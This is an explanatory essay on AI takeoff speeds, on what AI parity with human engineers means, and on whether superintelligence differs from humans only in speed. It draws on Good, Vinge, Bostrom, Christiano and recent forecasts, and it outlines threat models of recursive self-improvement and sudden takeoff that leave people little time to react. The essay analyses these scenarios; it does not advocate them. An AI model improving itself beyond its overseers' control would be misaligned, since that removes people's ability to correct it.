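# Hard and soft takeoff, matching human intelligence, and whether superintelligence differs from us only in speed

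## Takeoff, human level and superintelligence: the terms

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI roughly as able as a human being to AI far beyond any human being. Writers call a takeoff hard if it comes so suddenly that people have little time to react, and soft if it comes without sudden jumps. The starting point is "human-level" AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. The end point is *superintelligence*, AI that greatly outdoes people in virtually every intellectual field. None of these terms has a settled meaning, and many disputes about the future of AI are between people who use them differently.

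### From Good to Vinge

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). But most later writers start from the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs.

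Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. The better machine could do the same again, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. This loop, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving and each gain helps produce more, is now called *recursive self-improvement*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it could start even with a system that is worse than people in most respects but has a talent for programming and AI research.

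"Unquestionably" was too strong, because a loop can feed itself and still die out. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains this with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. If k is below 1, a reaction fades. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky names the outcomes "intelligence fizzle" (k below 1), "intelligence combustion" (k slightly above 1) and "intelligence explosion" (k well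 above 1, with quick returns), and also calls the last "hard takeoff" or "FOOM". Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence that minds behave the same way.

So recursive self-improvement can happen without a hard takeoff. AISafety.info, an introductory site, points out that a hard takeoff could also happen without recursive self-improvement, if ordinary improvements by human researchers produced a sudden leap before AI began improving itself.

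Good's definition also leaves open whether the machine surpasses everybody by thinking better thoughts or by thinking the same thoughts sooner. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer wrote for a NASA symposium, distinguishes the two. It uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge illustrates this with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner has eleven and a half days to plan for every second of the jailers' thought. Vinge argues that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the jailers that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

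"Strong superhumanity" is a better mind, something "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". Vinge conceded that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which he doubted would ever produce human insight. He also complained that many speculations about superintelligence were only about the weak kind.

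### Bostrom's three forms, and the rate of growth

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the current vocabulary. It distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present system. It is strongest at tasks that can be split into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organizing them better. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a certain cognitive ability and people who lack it.

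*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The guide also shows that the forms are not interchangeable. If the task is to find a fact on the internet, one person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed. There is no agreed way to define ten times the quality, which is one reason arguments about quality are harder to settle than arguments about speed.

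Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at from the start, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time create the others. For example, a mind that is at first only faster than ours could use its extra centuries of thinking time to design a better mind.

How quickly might all this happen? Bostrom's answer takes the form of a ratio:

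rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so a system with high recalcitrance improves little for a given amount of work. The rate at which intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If a human team of fixed size works on a system of fixed recalcitrance, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance stays fixed but the system does the design work itself, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. If recalcitrance then rises in proportion to intelligence because the easy improvements run out, growth becomes linear again. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth is faster than exponential.

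Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point after which most of the input to further progress comes from the AI. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the next chapter, describes a curve in which crossover comes some way after human level. Further up the curve, a single system equals all of human civilization. Above that is "strong superintelligence", which Bostrom defines as intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined.

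### What "hard" and "soft" measure

People have used both "hard or soft" takeoff and "fast or slow" takeoff to describe three different things: how long a takeoff lasts, whether it happens without jumps, and how much warning people get.

Takeoffs are most commonly classified by how long they take. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. These cut-offs reflect how much people could do in the time available. A slow takeoff gives governments time to respond and engineers time to test, a moderate one gives them some time but not enough to be confident, and a fast one leaves them entirely dependent on preparations already in place. Other writers use different cut-offs. In his conference talk *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge said a soft takeoff would take years and a hard one perhaps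 less than 100 hours. The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, says a soft takeoff takes years or decades and a hard one minutes, days or months. A takeoff of six months is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and between Vinge's two categories.

The start of takeoff is also hard to define. AI surpasses people at some tasks long before others, so there may be no single day when it reaches human level. Ajeya Cotra, who writes for Planned Obsolescence, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker form of AGI in mind. Their takeoffs look longer simply because they start counting earlier. Tom Davidson avoids this problem in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* by measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value,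 to AI that could automate all of them.

Continuity describes the shape of the progress curve. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the old pace would have produced the same gain. Building on that, Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. A weakness of this definition is that the result depends on which period they extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the recent trend would have missed the industrial revolution. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA rightly treats speed and continuity as separate dimensions, since a continuous curve can be very steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses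 the example of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot on its face is much higher than the spot a millimeter away. Davidson's own forecast was also continuous but steep, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them.

The third measure is how much warning people get, which writers often treat as part of the other two. Vinge's hard takeoff was short and also came "without obvious precursors", like an earthquake. Bostrom wrote of the fast case that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." But some people may get more warning than others. In the fast scenario that Cotra sketches, AI ability climbs quickly but smoothly inside the companies that build it, while physical technology, which is what everybody else sees, barely moves and then advances by centuries within months or even days. The same takeoff would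 look continuous to insiders and abrupt to everyone else. Warning also doesn't guarantee a response. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* stresses that the challenges, however visible, may arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

Different measures of takeoff give different results, so we have to choose which to base a definition on. The most useful definition depends mainly on whether people can react. A hard takeoff is so sudden that people have little time to react, and is traditionally said to take days to months. A soft takeoff has no sudden jumps and is traditionally said to take years or decades, though its later stages may be very fast.

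### Christiano's test, and why a smooth takeoff can end fast

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known attempt to make the terms testable. It proposes looking at the world economy instead of at the AI. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

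The test concerns the order of events, so a takeoff can pass it and still happen quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and we count from the year AI output reaches that level, the figures are as follows.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
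|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 0. Output rises by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before that, and if human output grows by even 1% a year, the factor passes 2 and the takeoff counts as "slow". AI output triples steadily every year, but annual growth in total output rises from 2% to 100% in four years. Tripling is close to the fastest AI growth that still counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. The preceding four years would look almost ordinary, and the takeoff would count as fast even though AI output still grew smoothly.

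Christiano's label "slow" has annoyed people ever since. The forum writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI starts to speed up AI development early on and not just near the end. Raemon prefers the terms smooth and sharp, or soft and hard. Cotra makes the related point that even on the view now called slow, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognizable within a matter of years. The test also does not fit every position. Yudkowsky, who disputes Christiano's forecast, expects growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ends, in which case a takeoff in progress would never show up in output figures.

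### Three claims

With the terms in place, it is possible to state separately three claims that people often run together.

The *parity claim* is that AI systems do some body of work, such as engineering, as well as the people who do it now.

A *takeoff claim* is a claim about how fast and how smoothly AI ability rises, whatever level it starts from or reaches.

The *speed-only claim* is that beyond some threshold minds differ only in speed and memory, not in what they can understand or discover.

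Parity is a level of intelligence and takeoff is a rate of improvement, so knowing one does not determine the other. The claim that superintelligence would differ from us only in speed is separate from both. If it is true, neither Vinge's strong superhumanity nor Bostrom's quality superintelligence can exist past the threshold.

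## What it would mean for AI engineers to equal human engineers

People use the claim that AI engineers equal human engineers to mean several different things. An AI system might fix a bug as well as an engineer does but cost more, take longer, or fail at the rest of the engineer's job. It might also match an ordinary engineer but fall well short of the best one.

### What the comparison covers

The narrowest comparison is the quality of the result on one task. If an engineer and an AI system fix the same bug equally well, they are equal in this sense, however long each took.

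Comparing engineers by work per hour takes into account how long they need for a task. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses the term "superhuman coder" for an AI that, among other things, finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer would need. The AI could do this without thinking 30 times as fast, for example by making fewer false starts.

Comparing work per dollar can give a very different answer. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist whom Jack Clark quotes in a newsletter, argues that if a truly human-level AI software engineer could run on the equivalent of one H100, a widely used AI chip, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current market rates for engineers. He says this is 15 times the going price, which implies a going price of about $17,000 a year. At that price, an AI exactly as good as a human engineer would do 15 times as much work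 per dollar. But companies would bid for the chips, and if the rent rose to match the engineer's salary, the same AI would do only as much work per dollar as the engineer. In 2007, the comparison favored humans. Hall (2007) estimated in *Self-improving AI* that a human-level AI would need one of the ten or so most powerful supercomputers in the world, a multimillion-dollar machine, to do the thinking of one ordinary person.

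AI could do most of an engineer's tasks without being able to do the whole job. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. In an interview covered in TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he said that this had happened at Anthropic, but that people had read too much into the prediction. If AI did nine tenths of an engineer's work instantly and the engineer did the last tenth at the old pace, each engineer would get ten times as much done, but the company would still need engineers. Benchmarks can miss that last tenth because they mostly consist of tidy tasks with clear answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmarks suggest.

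It is also hard to guess which jobs AI will match first. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but nearly the reverse has happened. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't do the job of Patel's video editor.

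The widest comparison is between organizations, where AI equals human engineers if a company that replaced its engineers with AI would get as much done as before. The AI could be worse than each engineer at some things and compensate by running many copies. But even if it were as good as each engineer, the company could be worse off if the engineers had been catching one another's mistakes and the AI's copies all made the same ones.

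### The average engineer and the best one

In research, it matters a lot which people AI has to match. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Tom Davidson's estimate that only "double digits" of top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI. If that's right, a company could run a million copies of an AI equal to the median researcher and still lack what those few people contribute.

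The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones that settle most of these questions in advance. The project's forecasters, who also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compare AI with the staff of a company trying to build AGI.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of the company's coding | The company's existing coders |
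| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All AI research and development | A staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | All AI research and development | Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median |
| Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median professional |

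An AI counts as an Automated Coder if it could replace all of a company's human coders and, using 5% of the company's computing power, keep work going as fast as they would without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It has 1% of the company's computing power for this. Because of these limits, an AI that did brilliant research but needed all the company's chips wouldn't qualify.

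"Superhuman" is a slightly misleading name, because a SAR only has to equal the best researcher in taste. A SAR can also be poor at everything outside AI research, but a TED-AI can't. The project's test for a TED-AI is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation. It doesn't have to do all those jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. People already use the term "TED-AI" more loosely. TheZvi, for example, describes a TED-AI as one that could automate all white-collar work.

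AC, SAR and TED-AI are all forms of parity, while SIAR and ASI lie beyond it. The forecasters treat research ability as a bell curve and measure distance in standard deviations. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, that is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR would be three times as far above it, at 9.3. On that curve, about one person in 100 billion billion would be that able. Nobody has data on ability at that level, so the scale is an extrapolation. The forecasters also assume that ability continues well past the best human, which contradicts the claim that superintelligence differs from us only in speed.

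### Why equal quality gives unequal output

The AI Futures Project used to require more of a SAR. It had to match what the company's best researchers could do if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. The current definition only requires a SAR to match their productivity. Under both definitions, a SAR is equal in quality to the best researcher, but under the older one it supplies 900 times as much labor.

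Real systems will probably be closer to the older definition in this respect. In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, Patel writes that today's AIs already work at "about 10 times human speed". Automated researchers would also work nights and weekends, and Patel estimates that each would do "roughly 50x" as much work a week as a human researcher. There are 168 hours in a week and 40 in a standard working week, so the sum is

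10 × (168 / 40) = 42

To reach 50, the human week would have to be about 34 hours, which is plausible after holidays and sick days. Both figures are for a single AI. A company with 1,000 copies would have the labor of 42,000 people, each no better at the job than the engineers it already had. Patel argued more generally in an earlier essay that the collective advantages of AIs, such as being easy to copy and merge, have nothing to do with raw IQ.

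Hall worked through a more extreme case. If computing kept getting cheaper at its historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. Hall calculated that it could

- get through an average book in one second and understand all of it;
- complete a college course in 10 minutes, homework and research included;
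- research and write a book in two or three hours;
- produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

Most of these figures are correct. Ten minutes at a thousand times human speed is equivalent to 167 hours of study, and two or three hours is equivalent to a year or more of full-time writing. But at that speed, a book that takes a person five or six hours to read would take about 20 seconds. At Patel's speedup of 42 times, a 40-year career would take just under a year. Hall's estimate of a couple of weeks seems to leave out the gain from working around the clock, which would shorten the career to three and a half days.

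Hall admits that it is hard not to think of such an intellect as more powerful than a human one. But nothing on the list requires an idea that a person couldn't have had.

Patel's figure also measures only the labor put in, and progress depends on what else the work needs. AI research needs experiments, and adding researchers doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, 42 times the labor makes the project less than twice as fast. Extra copies also help less than extra speed, because some steps have to come after others. In the AI Futures Project's model, the speed-up from extra coders is roughly the square root of their number, so 1,000 copies are equivalent to about a 32-fold increase in speed.

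### A level and a rate

AI could improve quickly or slowly after it reaches parity with human engineers. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, AI reaches the same SAR milestone, but the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and AI can't get to superintelligence until the company has more computing power. TheZvi writes that once people have a SAR they can use it to build better AIs, so they "quickly end up with" a TED-AI or superintelligence. That may well be right, but "quickly" is a claim about takeoff speed, and it needs more evidence than the AI's parity with the best researchers.

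Hall also argues that being able to build an equal doesn't imply being capable of unlimited self-improvement. If people are intelligent enough to build an AI equal to a human being, that AI would be intelligent enough to build another, and so on. Each AI in this series would be only as good as the last, so the series doesn't show that either the people or the AIs can improve themselves without limit. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion avoids this problem by starting from a machine that already far surpasses everyone.

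An obvious reply to Hall is that human engineers improve AI every year, so an AI equal to them could presumably continue that work and do much more of it per week. But this shows only that some improvement would follow, because improvements could still get harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them.

Hall suspected that the answer depends on which humans the AI equals. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. Hall thought that humanity, as a scientific community, has an unlimited ability to learn, and that unlimited feedback in AI would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Hall concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined. The need for a community now looks like a smaller obstacle than in 2007, because anyone with one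 such AI and enough chips can run thousands of copies, although the copies may lack the variety of opinion that Hall thought science needed.

### The four combinations

Since parity and takeoff are independent, there are four ways to combine them.

In a **gradual rise without parity**, AI gets a little better at engineering each year, and engineers give it longer tasks. People still decide what to build and have to step in when a project gets messy. AI companies keep improving their models at about the same pace.

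In one scenario, AI takes over all the engineering at an AI company, and the next year's models improve by about as much as the last year's did. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects something like this for part of the work. He thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that keeps large groups of chips running, which would make experiments far easier but wouldn't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also allows that automated AI research might only mean faster progress with the familiar kind of AI. Naam goes further in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing that even fully autonomous self-improvement might not run away. By Naam's estimate, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

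A gradual rise can continue past parity. Noahpinion points out that in three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and people don't count that as an intelligence explosion. It predicts that the current steady pace will make AI superhuman in most fields within relatively few years. On this account, AI equals human engineers one year, is clearly better the next, and is far better a decade later, without any sudden jump.

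Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI will reach parity with human researchers and then improve suddenly. Patel first argues that AI will be as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel then argues that automated research will compress so much progress into one year that AI will soon be at least as good as the best experts in every field. A reader can accept the first step and reject the second, which depends on AI research being the kind of work in which persistence and wide knowledge keep producing results.

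**Sudden rise without parity.** AI can speed up AI research before it equals the researchers, because a tool doesn't have to replace its users to make them faster. There is some evidence that this has begun. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Yet Patel cites Anthropic's count that its model Claude led only a little over a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

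A doubling falls short of a hard takeoff, but Patel describes how a hard takeoff could begin from here. Patel says AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but it could become very good at AI research because computers can check many of the results. It could then fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would be much more generally capable. In this case, parity across most jobs would be a result of the takeoff, not its starting point. A sudden rise could also stall below parity. For example, a new training method might take AI from the level of a trainee engineer to that of a competent one in a month, then give no further gains for years.

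### When people mistake one claim for the other

AI that only equals the engineers at an AI company could do their research, and each copy could work 42 times as much as one engineer. Whether this leads to a hard takeoff depends on how much progress the extra work produces. So if an engineering manager tells a government official that "AI will only equal our engineers", the manager may be right, but the official may be badly wrong to conclude that the takeoff will be soft and there will be decades to adjust.

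A soft takeoff would at most give us time to react as AI improves. Concluding that a soft takeoff means AI will only equal human engineers is the opposite mistake, and someone who made it might plan for AI colleagues who stay at about the human level. Noahpinion takes no position on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but predicts that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

People make similar mistakes when they deny these claims. After Patel's essay on automated research came out, a reader who used AI at work every day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". That is good evidence against parity in the reader's own job but much weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff, because Patel's argument requires AI to be good at AI research, not at the reader's job. Similarly, doubts about a hard takeoff are a poor reason to expect engineers to keep their jobs. Naam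 doubts that AI will explode into superintelligence any time soon, but still expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

The distinction matters because companies and governments need to know different things. A company deciding whether to keep hiring engineers mainly needs to know whether AI can match them across the whole job, and what it will cost. Governments also have to worry about how much AI would speed up research. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks the first country to develop AGI could probably impose its will on all the others if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If AI automated all of science but research only went modestly faster, the same six months would give that country a much smaller advantage.

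## The argument from universal computation

The best formal argument for the speed-only claim comes from the theory of computation. A *universal computer* is a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. People can follow programs by hand, and an AI is a program. So perhaps a patient person could do anything a superintelligence could, only much more slowly.

### Scrap paper, time and patience

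In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a human "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists the conditions that such a person's method had to meet. It had to consist of a finite number of exact instructions, produce the result in a finite number of steps, be simple enough for a person to carry out with only paper and pencil, and demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every method of this kind. Conversely, a person can work through any Turing machine's rules.

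Bostrom applied this to superintelligence long before writing the book of that name. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a post to an internet mailing list, asked whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if somebody sped it up enough. The argument that it could be has five steps:

1. Anybody of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.
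2. A Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical process can, and the brain is a mechanical process.
3. A finite superintelligence also does only what a Turing machine could do.
4. So some program does whatever the superintelligence does, and a person could carry out that program by hand.
5. If the person were fast enough, the results would arrive as quickly as the superintelligence's own.

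Bostrom set aside the physicist Roger Penrose's view that brains do something no computer can, and the possibility that the universe doesn't contain enough matter for the scrap paper. The person would also need the program. Bostrom guessed that a "universal intelligence algorithm" might be simple enough to memorize, and if it wasn't, the person could read it off the paper.

The second step needs more than the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what people can do by rote, not what brains or physical processes in general can do. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) explicitly makes the stronger assumption that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature. The difference hardly matters for AI, because an AI on a digital computer is already a program, and a person could in principle work through it with a pencil whether or not Penrose is right about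 brains.

The speed-up has to be finite. In a later message that Finney (1997) quotes, Bostrom pointed out that an infinitely fast computer could tell whether any program ever stops by running it and waiting a second. Turing had proved that no program can do this in general.

The argument holds up so far, but Bostrom then gave a recipe for doing the same with dogs. Someone trains twenty poodles for a few months to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine, with colored lights as input and a push of the paw as output. Their brains are then uploaded to a planet-sized computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a virtual tape and carry out the instructions written on it. Each dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, but not all twenty at the same moment, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The dogs then run the universal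 intelligence algorithm or simulate the brain of a human genius.

The voting would work well. If each dog were wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, at least ten of the twenty would be wrong on the same step less than twice in 10^15 steps, on average.

The recipe, though a joke, exposes a serious problem with using the argument to support the speed-only claim. That claim applies to minds beyond some threshold, which people usually place between other animals and humans. If following simple rules is enough to cross it, trained poodles have crossed it too, and a human genius differs from a poodle only in speed. Very few people who believe the speed-only claim would accept that.

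### Who is doing the thinking?

Under the subject line *Re: Genius dogs*, Yudkowsky (1997) replied that intelligence is a property of the program, regardless of whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carries out the steps. A sped-up brain would be superintelligent if intelligence means raw computing power, but not if it means what Yudkowsky called "smartness".

Anders Sandberg (1997) similarly distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence. Sandberg's example is an uploaded dog, which "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

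Vinge, who had given his own sped-up dog "a thousand years of doggy living" four years earlier, allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed. *Genius dogs* takes this exception to an extreme, since the program supplies all the cleverness. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats a version of the dog argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which no amount of extra speed lets a dog beat a decent human at chess. But a poodle in Bostrom's scheme could beat a grandmaster if the tape held a good chess program, though whether the dog itself would be playing chess is a separate question.

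The philosopher John Searle had made that question famous in 1980 with the Chinese room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the thought experiment. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to produce answers so good that they think somebody in the room speaks Chinese. He doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that no computer understands a language just by running a program.

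The most common objection to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant. Some philosophers replied that his head would then contain two minds, one that spoke only English and one that spoke only Chinese.

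Yudkowsky told Bostrom that the dog argument was wrong "for much the same reason as Searle". Searle had concluded that the whole system lacks something because the man inside it does, while Bostrom's post concluded that the person or dog inside the system can do something because the whole system can. The next day, Bostrom (1997) agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent and admitted that his original message was rather silly.

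The speed-only claim concerns what a person could understand or discover, so it doesn't depend on whether the room understands Chinese. Most people on both sides of the Chinese room debate agree that the man inside understands no Chinese. If he followed a superintelligence's program instead, he might write out a proof of a great theorem, symbol by symbol, and have no idea what it was about. In a 1961 Soviet short story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the forerunners of Searle's argument, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours passing binary numbers to one another, and the next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

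The man could study the proof afterwards and might come to understand it. But that would depend on his own mind, and his ability to follow rules is no evidence of whether he would succeed. The physicist David Deutsch argues that the man would, but from a different kind of universality, which concerns explanations rather than programs.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, objected that Bostrom had assumed the superintelligent program already existed, when the hard part is creating it (Finney 1997). He asked whether a person whose thinking ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence using only "his own native reasoning powers". He thought not, since he believed an average person would never come up with general relativity, no matter how long he spent on it. He suggested testing the idea by giving an average person unlimited time on the hardest Mensa questions. Sullivan (1997),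 who like Finney had no evidence, agreed that a dog's hardware rules it out, but thought that a normal person, or one not far above average, might succeed.

### How much work "only faster" is doing

Even if we ignore the question of who understands what, the speed difference in Bostrom's argument is enormous. Suppose an AI model needs about 10^12 arithmetic operations to produce one word-piece, the short chunk of text that language models write at each step. Somebody who does one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need

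10^12 × 10 seconds = 10^13 seconds ≈ 320,000 years

for a single word-piece, which is about as long as our species has existed. An answer of 500 word-pieces would take about 160 million years.

To keep up with a model that writes 50 word-pieces a second, this person would have to work 5 × 10^14 times faster. For comparison, light travels about 200 million times faster than a person walks. With the million-fold speed-up that Vinge gave his prisoner, each word-piece would still take almost four months. If the person instead worked 42 times faster, which is about how much more work Patel estimates an automated researcher could do, each word-piece would take about 7,500 years.

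Storing the model on paper would also be a problem. If each of its numbers takes part in two operations per word-piece, it has 500 billion numbers, which would fill 500 million pages at 1,000 to a page. None of this refutes the speed-only claim, which allows for differences in memory as well as speed. But people who say that a superintelligence would "only" be faster usually imagine a colleague who gets through a month's work in an hour. In the formal argument, "faster" covers every difference between a person with a pencil and the machine, including everything that makes the program clever.

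### Searching for the program

Finney objected that somebody has to supply the program. Leonid Levin, a founder of the theory of hard computational problems, had already found a partial answer in the early 1970s. His method, universal search, finds a suitable program without anybody knowing it in advance. It works on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, where a proposed answer can be checked by multiplying the factors together.

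Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a plain account of how it works. Run every possible program at the same time, but give the short ones more of it. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 2^−*l*, so each additional bit halves its share. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it, and stop at the first one that is correct. If the best program for the problem has length *l*, then

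total time ≤ 2^*l* × (the best program's running time + the time to check its answer)

The factor 2^*l* depends on the length of the best program but not on the size of the problem. If a superintelligence uses a program of a given length, universal search is slower by at most the same factor on both small and huge problems.

This supports the speed-only claim much better than the poodles do. A person could learn the method in an afternoon and use it to eventually find any checkable answer that any superintelligence could find by running a program. They wouldn't need to be given the superintelligence's methods, because the search would eventually find those too. The problem is that the factor is very large.

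| Length of the best program | Universal search is slower by up to |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 times |
| 20 bits | about 1 million times |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 times |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 times |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, which is very short for a program that does anything difficult. If such a program solved a problem in a microsecond, the bound on the search would be about 10^295 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. No physical speed-up could make up that difference, so the theorem supports the speed-only claim in principle but gives it almost no practical significance.

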